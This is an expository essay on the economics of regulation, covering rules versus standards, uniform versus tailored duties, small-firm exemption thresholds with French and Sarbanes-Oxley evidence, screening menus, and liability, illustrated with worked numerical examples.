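Lawmakers can bear the cost of classifying firms when they write the law, or leave it to the people who later apply the law. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) uses "rule" for a command whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as a speed limit, and "standard" for one that an adjudicator gives content after the event, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. A numerical limit on air pollution is a rule in his sense, though most people would call it a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use because firms and then courts have to work out what the law demands in each case. The duty of reasonable care in California's SB 1047 would have required them to do this.

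The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how many cases will arise. Suppose an agency can determine which kinds of plant are dangerous and write the answer into a rule for $2 million, while deciding whether a single plant is dangerous under a standard costs $50,000. The rule is cheaper if more than 40 cases arise. The $2 million would probably be wasted on a kind of plant that may never exist.

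A firm has to choose its precautions before any court has classified it. If it can easily look up its category, it is more likely to do what the law intends. Under a standard, it has to predict how somebody will classify it later, and some firms will predict wrongly or not try.

Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice of how detailed the law should be, though people often assume that rules must be crude and that standards fit each case closely. A rule can have one category or fifty, and a court applying a standard can consider many facts about a firm or only a few. People who complain that a rule covers harmless firms and omits dangerous ones are often objecting that it is too simple, and lawmakers could respond with a more detailed rule. Type-specific and uniform duties can therefore each be set by a rule or a standard.

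Lawmakers can write a specific rule only if they know what it should require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that governments start regulating the most capable AI systems with broad principles and move towards specific rules over time. It assumes that the risks are changing quickly and that regulators have little expertise but can still judge a company's practices better than they could prescribe them. In Kaplow's terms, a detailed rule might go out of date before its benefits had covered the cost of writing it. Principles do not remove that cost, since Schuett and colleagues also want regulators and outside parties to watch closely how developers comply, and governments to build the capacity for this urgently.

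### Uniform duties that sort firms anyway

A uniform duty may sort firms because some of them disobey it. In *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards*, the working-paper version of *The social cost of uniform regulatory standards in a hierarchical government* (1990), Jones and Scotchmer argue that a firm will comply only if this costs less than the penalty it expects for not complying. They are answering the usual complaint, which the article also takes up, that a uniform standard makes every firm comply whatever the cost. An agency that chose its enforcement policy to maximise welfare could use this selective compliance to avoid the inefficiency.

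Suppose compliance prevents harm worth 4 at every firm and costs half of the firms 1 and the other half 6. Full compliance yields a net benefit of 3 at the low-cost firms and a loss of 2 at the high-cost firms, an average net benefit of 0.5. If the fine is instead 16 and inspectors visit a quarter of all firms, the expected penalty is 4. The low-cost firms then comply, the high-cost firms risk the fine, and the average net benefit is 1.5, because the fine only transfers money. No firm has to reveal its costs, which helps because compliance costs are often private information, as Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser note.

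Jones and Scotchmer doubt that a real agency would stop there, because it is likely to care more about the benefits of compliance than about the costs. If it gives the benefits double weight, it will value compliance at 8 per firm and try to make the expensive firms comply as well, which in the example means visiting at least three-eighths of all firms. The legislature can prevent this by funding fewer visits. Jones and Scotchmer also find that it helps to let the agency keep some of the penalties as part of its funding.

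If the agency has a good indication of each firm's costs, the right budget can make the remaining distortion very small. This is probably because an agency that wants as much compliance as possible but has limited money will start with the firms that are easiest to persuade, which are also the ones that ought to comply. A tight budget may therefore be the only constraint that a biased but well-informed agency needs.

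This mechanism, like the charge for omitted precautions in the previous section, sorts firms by cost rather than harm. If the expected fine rose with the harm a firm could do, someone would have to assess that harm, and the regulator would again be classifying firms.

A limit can also sort the firms that obey it, because it constrains some and not others. *Prices versus Quantities Reconsidered* (Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman, 2004) points out that most quantity regulations set a maximum and that some firms would stay below it anyway, just as a speed limit doesn't affect slow drivers. Economists had usually modelled such limits as orders to reach an exact level, and modelling them as maximums instead can change the best limit considerably.

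Suppose half of an industry's firms would use 10 units of a polluting input if left alone, and the other half would use 3. The value of one more unit falls steadily from 10 to 0 at the large users and from 3 to 0 at the small ones, and each unit causes damage of 2. If every firm had to use exactly the same amount, the best amount would be 4.5. But a limit of 4.5 does not affect the small users, so the regulator can set the limit at 8, the best level for the large ones.

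The resulting rule sets a single limit but treats the two groups quite differently. It singles out large users, which are not necessarily the dirtiest firms. In the model of Brozović and colleagues, a productive firm with clean technology may pollute less than an unproductive one with dirty technology, and the limit may then constrain only the clean firm.

### Tailored duties and the inspector's budget

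Enforcement may help a uniform duty fit different firms, but it gets harder when the duty varies by type. Inspectors have to find out what a firm did under either kind of duty. If the duty depends on the firm's type, they also have to find out the type, so the same budget pays for fewer inspections.

Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, analyse this trade-off for financial reports. An entrepreneur wants to sell a project that costs 1 to carry out. A risky project pays 2 if it succeeds, so it is worth carrying out if its chance of success is above one-half. A less risky project pays 1.5 if it succeeds, so its chance must be above two-thirds. Only the entrepreneur knows which kind of project she has and how likely it is to succeed. Investors buy only if she issues a favourable report, and the accounting standard sets a benchmark, the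 minimum chance of success a project needs for such a report. A rules-based standard has one benchmark for both kinds of project, while a principles-based standard in effect has one for each.

She always gains from a favourable report, so the standard works only through the threat of investigation. The penalty is proportional to how far the project falls short of its benchmark. She will misreport if the sale price exceeds the penalty she expects, so fewer investigations lead to more misreporting.

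If the penalties are severe enough, two benchmarks are better because the regulator can then ensure that investors fund exactly the worthwhile projects. If the penalties are very light, entrepreneurs exaggerate so much that the regulator has to set both benchmarks at the maximum to restrain them. The tailored standard is then a uniform one with fewer investigations, so the regulator should choose the ordinary uniform standard. For penalties in between, a uniform standard can still be better because it deters more misreporting.

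Their formulas show how large these ranges can be. Suppose the two kinds of project are equally common and inspectors can investigate 20 per cent of favourable reports under a single benchmark. Under two benchmarks, they must also establish the kind of project, which doubles the cost of an investigation, so they can investigate only 10 per cent. Let *k* be the penalty for each unit of shortfall, as a multiple of the project's cost. With *k* = 5, a project whose chance of success is 10 percentage points too low brings a penalty of half its cost. The single benchmark achieves its best possible result once *k* reaches about 4.2. The regulator can use two different benchmarks only when *k* exceeds 6. They do better than the single benchmark only above about 7, and they achieve the ideal result at about 11.3.

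The extra severity gains little, because with adequate penalties the single benchmark already achieves about 97 per cent of the surplus that two perfectly enforced benchmarks would. This figure depends on how similar the two kinds of project are in the example, and tailoring would gain more if firms differed more. But the comparison suggests that a regulator should work out how much surplus a uniform duty loses before spending its inspection budget on identifying firms' types.

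Schantl and Wagenhofer conclude that when many countries share accounting standards but differ in their capacity to detect and punish violations, the standards can cause bad investments in some of those countries.

Heavier penalties do not always fix weak deterrence. When investigations produce noisy information, inspectors sometimes punish an entrepreneur who complied, so very high penalties can lead to worse investment than moderate ones. If inspectors can distinguish only broad groups of projects, the best standard is a hybrid of type-specific and uniform duties. The regulator can vary the benchmark between groups but must apply a single benchmark within each.

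## Thresholds that firms can choose to stay below

The tests in the previous section misclassified firms by accident. If the regulator sorts firms by size instead, a firm can change its own classification by hiring fewer people or selling less.

### The case for exempting small firms

The economic case for exempting small firms starts from the fixed costs described in the first section. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, compares these costs with a rule's benefit, which usually grows in proportion to the firm's size. Below a certain size, the fixed cost therefore exceeds the benefit.

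If the hazard plan costs $5,000 a year and prevents $100 of harm per press, it is worthwhile in any firm with more than 50 presses. It yields a net gain of $15,000 in the factory with 200 presses and a net loss of $4,800 in the workshop with two.

Audit fees in the United States show how heavy fixed costs can be for small companies. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that, among companies that filed reports on their internal financial controls in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14 per cent of revenue for those with a market value of up to $75 million and 0.13 per cent for those above $1 billion.

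Small firms can sometimes share a fixed cost. Bradford mentions contractors who sell the same standard pension plan to many employers, which is cheaper than designing one for each. Once he also counts the costs of the exemption itself, he no longer finds a general case for exempting small firms, though some exemptions will be efficient.

In Brock and Evans's tiering model, regulators tax harmful activities, and firms differ in their managers' ability. Both the firm and the agency bear costs when the tax is collected. Kaplow objects that the government in this model can observe each firm's type. A government with that much information could more or less order each firm to behave efficiently. Real agencies usually see only a proxy such as output, so an able manager can pass for a less able one by producing less.

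Kaplow also points out that small firms often can't pay large damages and have less of a reputation to lose, so fines and lawsuits deter them less. Economists commonly give this as a reason to regulate firms in advance, yet the firms to which it applies most strongly are often exempt from regulation.

### One firm near the threshold

In Kaplow's model, the regulator sees how much each firm produces but not how productive it is. Firms that produce more than a threshold must comply with the duty, which costs them a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Compliance reduces the harm from each unit but does not eliminate it.

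Suppose a firm can sell any amount at a price of 10, and making *q* units costs it *q*²/2. Compliance costs 8 plus 1 per unit, and the threshold is 5 units. Each regulated unit causes harm of 1.

| | Above the threshold, regulated | At the threshold, exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 9 | 5 |
| Revenue | 90 | 50 |
| Production cost | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| Compliance cost | 17 | 0 |
| Profit | 32.5 | 37.5 |
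| Total harm if an exempt unit causes harm of 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Total harm if an exempt unit causes harm of 1.5 | 9 | 7.5 |

The firm earns 5 more by shrinking, so it shrinks. If each exempt unit causes harm of 3, total harm rises by 6 and society is worse off by 1. If each exempt unit causes harm of only 1.5, total harm falls because the firm makes much less, so shrinking to avoid the duty benefits everyone else as well as the firm.

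Firms can also shrink too little. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 4, the firm would earn 32 by shrinking to qualify for the exemption and 32.5 by complying and making 9 units, so it complies. If each exempt unit causes harm of 1.5, shrinking would have reduced the firm's profit by 0.5 and the harm to others by 3.

A threshold can be useful even when no firm complies. Without regulation, this firm would make 10 units and earn 50. If the threshold is 9, it cuts its output by one unit and earns 49.5, more than the 32.5 it would earn by complying. The firm loses 0.5, and society avoids the harm from one unregulated unit, which is 1.5 or 3. All of the benefit comes from the firm cutting output to avoid regulation, which people usually regard as a defect of exemptions.

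### Choosing the threshold

When many firms differ in productivity, an intermediate threshold divides them into three groups. The most productive firms produce more than the threshold and comply with the regulation. Firms of middling productivity bunch exactly at the threshold. The least productive firms' preferred output is already below the threshold, so they produce as if there were no regulation.

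The firms bunched below the threshold are there for different reasons. Without the exemption, some would have produced more and complied. Others would have produced less, or closed because they couldn't cover the duty's fixed cost, so the exemption lets them expand.

Raising the threshold a little has two effects on welfare. Some firms that were complying now drop to the threshold, and the firms already bunched there produce slightly more. In simplified notation, Kaplow's condition is that the best intermediate threshold makes these effects sum to zero:

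*n*(*rQ* − *et*) + *B*(*p* − *m* − *e*) = 0

Here *t* is the threshold, *r* is the harm from a regulated unit and *e* is the harm from an exempt unit. *Q* is the output of a regulated firm that is indifferent between complying and shrinking, and *n* is the number of such firms that drop to the threshold for each one-unit increase in it. *B* is the number of bunched firms, *p* is the price and *m* is the average marginal cost of the bunched firms.

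When a firm reduces its output to the threshold, the harm it causes changes from *rQ* to *et*. Total harm can rise or fall because the firm produces fewer units, but each unit does more harm when exempt.

Expansion by firms already at the threshold can also help or hurt society. The firm in the example would spend 5 to make one more unit and sell it for 10. If that unit causes harm of 3, society gains 2. A less productive firm may already be making as much as it wants at the threshold because its next unit would cost 10. That unit would add nothing to profit and still cause harm of 3, so society would lose 3.

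Compliance costs do not appear in the condition, although saving them is the usual reason for an exemption. They cancel because a firm that is indifferent between complying and shrinking would save as much in compliance costs by shrinking as it would lose in profit on the units it no longer made. Only the change in harm is left. In the example, the firm is indifferent at a threshold of about 4.08, where it would earn 32.5 either way. Shrinking would save it 17 in compliance costs and lose it 17 in profit.

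Compliance costs still matter indirectly because they determine which firms are close to shrinking. Kaplow shows that the regulator should not necessarily exempt more firms when compliance becomes more expensive.

Suppose there is a large firm with the same production costs as before and a small firm that spends *q*² to make *q* units. Regulated output causes no harm, exempt output causes harm of 5 per unit, and compliance costs 16 plus 1 per unit. The best threshold is 2.5. At that output, the small firm's next unit would cost 5 to produce and cause harm of 5, which together equal the price. The large firm keeps complying, because it would cut its output to avoid regulation only if the threshold were above about 2.9.

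If the fixed compliance cost rises from 16 to 24, the large firm will shrink to stay below any threshold above about 1.8. Keeping it regulated is still worthwhile at the higher cost, so the regulator should lower the threshold to about 1.8.

The best exemption can also be zero, however high the compliance costs are. Suppose each exempt unit sells for 10 and causes harm of 12, so society would be better off without it, while regulated output causes almost no harm. The regulator should then exempt nobody and let firms that can't afford to comply close.

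Kaplow's paper is theoretical, but it cites evidence that exemptions can move harmful production to small firms. Becker and Henderson found that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this shift contributed to worse air quality. In 2015, China decided to shut down small businesses that were causing a disproportionate share of its water pollution.

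### French firms with 49 workers

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 workers. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and send the authorities monthly details of its employment contracts. Collective dismissals also become more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these laws from tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They used the fact that, in many countries, the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. In France, the line has a bulge just below 50 workers and a gap just above, then continues at the same slope but lower down.

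The bulge and the gap come from firms that stay small to avoid the duties. The lower line suggests that firms that cross the threshold also employ fewer people than they otherwise would, as if each worker had become more expensive. For manufacturing firms in 2000, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimate depends on how quickly a firm's returns are assumed to diminish as it grows, and other assumptions gave figures from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent.

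Firms' behaviour around the threshold supports this interpretation. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 workers had the same number for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47 workers and 2 per cent of those with 52. Average productivity was unusually high just below the threshold, as one would expect if some of the more productive firms were limiting their size. Annual hours per worker also rose by about 3.6 per cent just below 50 workers, so some firms seem to have used overtime instead of hiring.

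The study's best-known result is that the laws reduced welfare by 3.4 per cent of GDP. Most of this loss has causes other than bunching. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 per cent, nearly all of it firms' spending on compliance. Having workers in the wrong firms accounts for a loss of about 0.02 per cent of GDP. The rest of the 3.4 per cent arises mainly because French wages do not fall enough to offset the cost of the duties, so unemployment rises.

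These figures also leave out most of the laws' possible benefits. Garicano and colleagues checked whether workers seemed to value the duties, in which case they should accept lower pay in firms above the threshold, but wages showed no such drop. This check would miss benefits to other people, such as lower public health spending because of fewer accidents. In Kaplow's terms, the study measures the costs to firms and workers but not *r* and *e*, the harm with and without regulation, so it can't establish whether 50 is a good threshold.

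### American companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal financial controls and an outside auditor to report on the assessment. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies whose public float (the market value of shares held by people who do not control the company) was below $75 million.

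Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, examined whether companies kept their float below $75 million to remain exempt. Because a company may be small for many reasons, they compared exempt companies with others of fairly similar size that the SEC had already classified as above the threshold. For most of the period, those companies could leave that classification only if their float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years in a row, so the $75 million threshold made little difference to them.

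The researchers took the difference between the two groups from June 2003 to the end of 2005, after the first postponement for small companies, and subtracted the difference between comparable groups from 1999 to 2001. Their sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year. After the postponement, the exempt companies' probability of having a float below $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Across the whole sample, that probability was 77 per cent.

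Exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. Some of their methods exploited the timing of the test. The SEC measured a company's float on a single day each year, the last trading day of its second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can push the share price down temporarily.

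Forgone investment is a real loss to society, while well-timed bad news may do society little harm. Managers may have kept their companies below the threshold to spare shareholders an expensive audit, or to avoid controls that would limit what they could take for themselves. Gao and colleagues do not try to distinguish between these motives. If the second was common, the exemption was most attractive to companies whose investors had the most to gain from the audit.

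The episode also shows that bunching need not last. Its overall scale was modest, and it had virtually disappeared by 2010.

### Compliance costs by firm size

Fixed costs raise small firms' compliance spending relative to their size, while exemptions lower it. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) examined which effect is stronger across the American economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*.

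They rated how closely each of 19,636 tasks in a database of occupations was related to regulation. They combined these ratings with a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The average was 1.34 per cent on their strictest definition and 3.33 per cent on a broad one that includes tax compliance.

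The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. It is about 47 per cent higher for mid-sized firms than for the smallest firms, and about 18 per cent higher than for the largest. The rise is consistent with more duties applying as firms grow. The share may then fall because some compliance costs are fixed and because larger firms tend to give the work to specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that differences in how strictly agencies enforce the rules explain much of the pattern.

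The result is consistent with the finding that uniform rules burden small firms most, because it describes spending after exemptions have taken effect. It suggests that relief for the smallest firms leaves a relatively heavy burden on firms that have outgrown the exemptions but are still too small to comply cheaply.

The measure omits spending on outside lawyers and accountants, which according to surveys makes up 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing. Very small firms probably rely on outside help more than average, so the study may understate their burden. The measure also omits the initial cost of learning the rules and any investment that firms abandon because of regulation.

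### Making thresholds harder to avoid

One remedy is to phase in the duty as output rises. In the example, the firm's compliance cost jumps from 0 to 13 as soon as it produces more than 5 units. Suppose the cost instead rises evenly from 0 at 5 units to the full 17 at 9 units. This removes the jump, but each extra unit in this range adds 4.25 to the compliance cost, so the firm makes only 5.75 units.

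With a gentler slope of 2 per unit above the threshold, the firm would make 8 units. But the duty's cost would reach 17 only at 13.5 units, so many fairly large firms would carry out only part of the duty. Some duties also can't be divided. Bradford gives the example of a rule that requires one portable toilet for every 50 outdoor workers, since a firm with one worker can't install a fiftieth of a toilet.

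A law can also spread its duties over several thresholds, as Portugal's labour laws do. Garicano and colleagues note that firms in Portuguese data do not clearly cluster at any one size. Spreading the thresholds may mainly make the distortion harder to detect. Kaplow quotes research by Braguinsky and colleagues, who concluded that many small costs can together discourage growth significantly.

In France, introducing the duties gradually as firms grow would leave most of their cost in place. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost a firm with exactly 50 workers only about a fifth of one worker's pay in total. The greater burden is the 2.3 per cent that the duties add to the cost of every further worker.

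Averaging size over a longer period makes temporary manipulation less useful. A company that has to keep its average share price low for three years can't rely on one quarter of bad news. But averages respond slowly to growth, and a rapidly growing firm may be the one the regulator most needs to cover. If a firm's turnover doubles each year, from $1 million to $2 million to $4 million, its three-year average is only $2.3 million, so a $3 million threshold would leave it exempt.

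Averaging headcount over time doesn't stop firms from staying small permanently. The French tax records average it over four quarters, and there is still an obvious bulge in the number of firms with 49 employees. Requiring firms to stay small for several years before they can leave the heavier category prevents them from moving in and out, but it also gives firms just below the threshold another reason not to cross, because they would be bound by the heavier duties for longer. The SEC relaxed its exit rule in December 2005 so that a company could leave as soon as its float fell below $50 million.

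The regulator could also use more than one proxy. A French firm that asks its staff to work longer hours can grow without increasing its headcount, but its turnover will probably rise. If the heavier duty applies to any firm that exceeds either a headcount limit or a turnover limit, a firm has to hold down both to avoid it. This rule will also catch more harmless firms, such as a wholesaler with high turnover and few staff. If the duty applies only to firms that exceed both limits, it will catch fewer harmless firms, but a firm can avoid it by holding down whichever measure is easier to reduce. Each extra proxy also needs a definition and someone to check it, and French laws already define the number of workers in several slightly different ways.

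Firms may split into subsidiaries that each stay below the threshold. Counting a group's companies together makes this harder, but the regulator then has to establish who controls whom. Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the French pattern, since the break at 50 also appears among companies that don't belong to a group.

Kaplow considers a more radical remedy: charging firms for the harm they cause. If the regulator charges *e* for every exempt unit and *r* for every regulated one, it can let firms decide whether to comply. With charges of 3 and 1, the firm in the example would earn 24.5 by making 7 exempt units and 24 by making 8 regulated ones. It would stay exempt, which is also slightly better for society, because the charges make its profit equal to its contribution to welfare.

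Governments rarely charge both exempt and regulated firms for the harm their output causes, and doing so would require the regulator to know the harm per unit under both regimes. If the regulator charges only exempt firms, and some firms comply while others stay just below the threshold to avoid regulation, the best charge is less than the harm exempt output causes and may be zero. A charge equal to that harm would lead some firms below the threshold to expand and become regulated, and they would then pay nothing for the harm they still caused.

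## Letting firms sort themselves through a choice of duties

Tests and size thresholds sort firms using evidence that is noisy or that firms can manipulate. A regulator can instead offer a *menu*, a set of duties from which each firm chooses, designed so that different types of firm prefer different options. A firm's choice then reveals its type, which the regulator could not observe.

### Paying for the truth

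In Baron and Myerson's model, a monopolist knows its cost per unit and the regulator doesn't. Suppose the cost is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and customers buy 10 − *p* units at a price of *p*. A regulator who knew the cost would set the price equal to it. Customers would then buy 8 units from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost one.

If the regulator asks firms their costs, a low-cost firm will claim to have high costs, sell 6 units at a price of 4 and make a profit of 12. A menu therefore has to satisfy two conditions. *Participation* means each type does at least as well by accepting its option as by refusing to operate. *Incentive compatibility* means each type does at least as well with its own option as with the one designed for the other type. To get a low-cost firm to accept a price of 2, the regulator has to leave it a profit of at least 12, which is its *information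 rent*.

The regulator can reduce this rent by making the other option less attractive to a liar. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give the best price for the high-cost firm as

*p*ᴴ = *c*ᴴ + (1 − *α*)(*c*ᴴ − *c*ᴸ)*φ*/(1 − *φ*)

where *c*ᴴ and *c*ᴸ are the two possible costs, *φ* is the probability of the low one, and *α* is what a dollar of profit is worth to the regulator compared with a dollar in consumers' pockets. If *α* is one-half, the price rises from 4 to 5. A high-cost firm then sells 5 units and makes a profit of 5, which the regulator takes back as a fee. A low-cost firm that lied would earn 3 on each of 5 units and pay the fee, so its rent falls from 12 to 10. The high-cost firm's customers pay more than the product costs to make, purely so that a different kind of firm gains less by lying. The low-cost firm's price stays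 at 2, because a high-cost firm has no wish to imitate it.

Laffont and Tirole (1986) studied a regulator who can see the result a firm achieves but not how hard that was. In their model the result is a low production cost, but the reasoning also applies to safety. Suppose each unit of care prevents harm worth 4, and *x* units of care cost half of the firms *x*²/2 and the other half 3*x*²/2. The best duties are 4 units for low-cost firms and about 1.33 for high-cost firms. If the regulator pays firms for their care, a low-cost firm that takes the lighter duty will keep as profit about 1.78 of a payment meant to cover a high-cost firm's expenses. A regulator who again values profit at half should cut the lighter duty to 1, which reduces that profit to 1.

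A menu separates the types completely, but its duties are further apart than the ideal ones because the regulator has to weaken the lighter duty so that low-cost firms don't want it. With the error-prone tests discussed earlier, the best duties moved closer together because each group contained some firms of the wrong type.

*Optimal Environmental Regulation Under Asymmetric Information* (Spulber 1988) models polluting firms with private information about their costs. It finds that the regulator can achieve the full-information result only if the gains from trade in the industry's product, minus the damage from pollution, exceed the firms' information rents. Spulber's working paper describes this as a budget-balancing problem, since the industry's net gain has to finance the rents. If the net gain is 100 and honest reporting requires rents of 60, the industry can pay them. If the rents are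 120, the regulator has to accept output and pollution below their ideal levels, so private information can make pollution policy too strict as well as too lax.

Bontems and Bourgeon explain that limiting rents also makes the rate of a pollution tax vary with the amount a firm emits. The cost of cutting the last unit of pollution then differs between firms, so a given reduction costs society more than necessary.

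But the regulator can sometimes learn a firm's type without paying a rent. In the monopoly example, suppose the firm with the lower cost per unit also has a higher fixed cost, perhaps because it bought better machinery. If it pretends to be the other type, it gains 12 on the units it sells but forgoes compensation for the extra fixed cost, which it has to hide. Applied to these numbers, a result reported by Armstrong and Sappington implies that neither type gains by lying if the fixed costs differ by between 12 and 16.

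### When a single duty is best

A menu of duties can separate firms only by giving the stricter duty to those for which the extra care costs less. Suppose each unit of care at a dangerous firm prevents harm worth 12, and *x* units cost the firm 3*x*²/2. At a safe firm, each unit prevents harm worth 2, and *x* units cost *x*²/2. The best duties are 4 units for the dangerous firm and 2 for the safe one. But raising care from 2 to 4 units costs the dangerous firm 18 and the safe firm only 6. A reward between 6 and 18 for taking the stricter duty would attract only the safe firm, and a larger reward would attract both.

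Under these conditions, the regulator does best by giving both types the same duty, which is called *pooling*. If the types are equally common and payments only transfer money, the best single duty is 3.5.

Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, describe a similar conflict for a monopolist that knows the demand for its product better than the regulator does. If each further unit is cheaper to make than the last, the ideal price falls as demand rises. But the firm will reveal demand truthfully only if the price rises with demand, so under certain conditions the regulator should set one price regardless of what the firm knows. Pooling would be best even if the regulator did not mind leaving the firm its rents.

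### A strict track and a light track

Suppose a safety law offers two tracks. The strict track costs any firm 10. The light track costs 2, but the firm must accept an audit and pay a penalty *P* if the audit finds it risky. The audit finds 2 per cent of safe firms and 30 per cent of risky firms to be risky.

A safe firm expects the light track to cost 2 + 0.02*P*, which is less than 10 if *P* is below 400. A risky firm expects it to cost 2 + 0.3*P*, which is more than 10 if *P* is above about 26.7. Between those values, safe firms choose the light track and risky firms choose the strict one.

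| Penalty | Safe firm's expected cost on the light track | Risky firm's expected cost on the light track | Who chooses the light track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 8 | Both types |
| 100 | 4 | 32 | Safe firms only |
| 500 | 12 | 152 | Neither type |

An audit that misses 70 per cent of risky firms would be a poor way to classify them directly. If one firm in five is risky and the regulator puts every firm that passes on the light track, about 15 per cent of the firms on it will be risky. With a penalty of 100, the same audit keeps all risky firms off the light track, because they know their own type and don't want to risk the penalty. The regulator doesn't need to know how common risky firms are, since the same range of penalties works whatever their share.

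Heavier penalties can also replace some auditing. If inspectors audit only one in ten firms on the light track, the range becomes 267 to 4,000. Armstrong and Sappington show that if penalties have no upper limit and firms care only about their average profit, even an imprecise audit can eliminate information rents.

In practice, penalties have a limit. If firms can pay at most 20, a risky firm expects the light track to cost 8, so it joins the safe firms there and the menu no longer separates the two types. The regulator could fix this with an audit that catches more than 40 per cent of risky firms, or with an entry fee of 3 for the light track. Even if the fee reduced the penalty a firm could pay to 17, a risky firm would expect the light track to cost 10.1 in total, and a safe firm would expect it to cost 5.34.

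Here too, regulation can drive safe firms out of business. A safe firm that earns only 3 before paying for regulation will close if *P* is above 50. Even at a penalty of 100, one safe firm in fifty pays 100 for nothing. A small firm may fear that risk more than its average cost of 4 suggests.

If the menu works, every firm on the light track is safe, so every penalty there falls on an innocent firm. The regulator will be tempted to waive the penalties or stop auditing. Once firms expect that, risky ones will move to the light track. The regulator therefore has to commit itself to the audits, even though they will look pointless when the menu is working.

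The auditor must also be honest. A risky firm that faces a penalty of 100 would spend up to 100 on bribing the auditor to hide the result. In a model that Armstrong and Sappington take from Laffont and Tirole, the government prevents this by rewarding inspectors for incriminating evidence. If secrecy and legal danger make the firm spend 1.25 for every 1 the inspector receives, a reward of 80 is enough to deter the bribe. Inspectors in the model cannot fabricate evidence. If real inspectors can, the reward gives them a reason to accuse safe firms.

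### Why firms won't simply report their harm

Without the audit, both types of firm would choose the light track, because it would cost them 2 rather than 10. Kang proves a general version of this in a model where people differ in how much they want a good and in how much their consumption affects others. Two people who want the good equally will rank any set of options in the same way, even if one does far more harm, because the harm falls on someone else. No menu can therefore separate them by how much harm they do, except when a person is exactly indifferent between two options.

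Kang's model is about consumers, but the argument requires only that the harm leave the person's own payoff unchanged, so it applies equally to two firms with the same costs. The audit makes their payoffs differ, because a risky firm expects to pay 0.3*P* on the light track and a safe one only 0.02*P*. A menu still requires evidence about harm, though it can make good use of weak evidence.

A regulator without such evidence might still hope to infer harm from what people choose. If the heaviest users of a good also did the most harm per unit, their purchases would identify them. Kang asks what a regulator should do when it knows the average harm per unit but not whether that harm is higher for heavy or light users, and judges each policy by its worst possible result.

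His answer is a ceiling on quantity, with no intervention below it. Under any incentive-compatible policy, people who want the good more will consume at least as much as those who want it less. The worst case is therefore that the heaviest consumers cause all the harm. Restricting light consumers would then prevent no harm, so the regulator should restrict only the heavy ones.

Suppose heavy and light consumers are equally common and would choose 10 and 3 units if left alone, like the large and small users in the earlier example of a quantity limit. Harm per unit still averages 2, but the regulator no longer knows who causes it. Kang's condition then gives a ceiling of 6 units, lower than the 8 that was best when every unit did the same harm. The table compares average welfare per person under this ceiling and under a tax of 2 per unit.

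| Who causes the harm | Ceiling of 6 units | Tax of 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy consumers only | 11.25 | 9.25 |
| Everyone equally | 14.25 | 16.25 |
| Light consumers only | 17.25 | 23.25 |

The ceiling has a better worst case than the tax, but it does worse in the other two cases, by 2 and by 6. A regulator who thought all three cases equally likely would choose the tax. Kang also finds that a tax equal to the average harm is the best policy if the regulator knows that people with higher demand tend to do less harm per unit.

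The result rests on demanding assumptions. The regulator has to know the average harm and something about demand, but not how concentrated the harm is in a few people, and it has to judge policies only by their worst case. For rare disasters, even the average harm may be unknown. Kang extends the argument to an industry that can reduce its pollution at an uncertain cost and with uncertain benefits. The best policy there is a fixed minimum reduction, which a government could implement with tradable permits. That version treats the industry as a whole, so the regulator cannot use it to distinguish one firm from another. Kang also warns that his result does not justify neglecting chances to collect better information.

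### Charges and liability

If firms had to pay for all the harm they cause, they would take that harm into account, and the regulator would not need to offer them a menu of duties. The single charge described earlier sorted firms only by cost, but liability can also sort them by harm. A court needs to measure the harm only after it has happened, so nobody has to classify the firm beforehand.

Economists have applied the same idea to monopolists. Armstrong and Sappington describe a scheme in which the regulator pays the firm the full value that consumers gain from its product. The firm then chooses the price that is best for society, even if only the firm knows its costs. But it also collects the entire gain, so the scheme is acceptable only to a regulator who doesn't care how the gain is divided between the firm and consumers.

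Liability has the opposite problem, since firms often can't pay enough. Suppose an accident would cause harm of 1,000 and the firm has assets of 50. It can lose only a twentieth of the harm, so in the simple model it takes a twentieth of the right amount of care. Another firm with assets of 50, whose accident would cause harm of 100, can also lose only 50. If their costs and chances of an accident are the same, the two firms take equal care, although the first should take ten times as much as the second. When the harm exceeds what firms can pay, liability works like a uniform duty set too low.

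Compulsory insurance would restore the incentive, but only if the insurer charged risky firms more. The insurer would then have to classify firms, and would face most of the difficulties that the regulator wanted to avoid.

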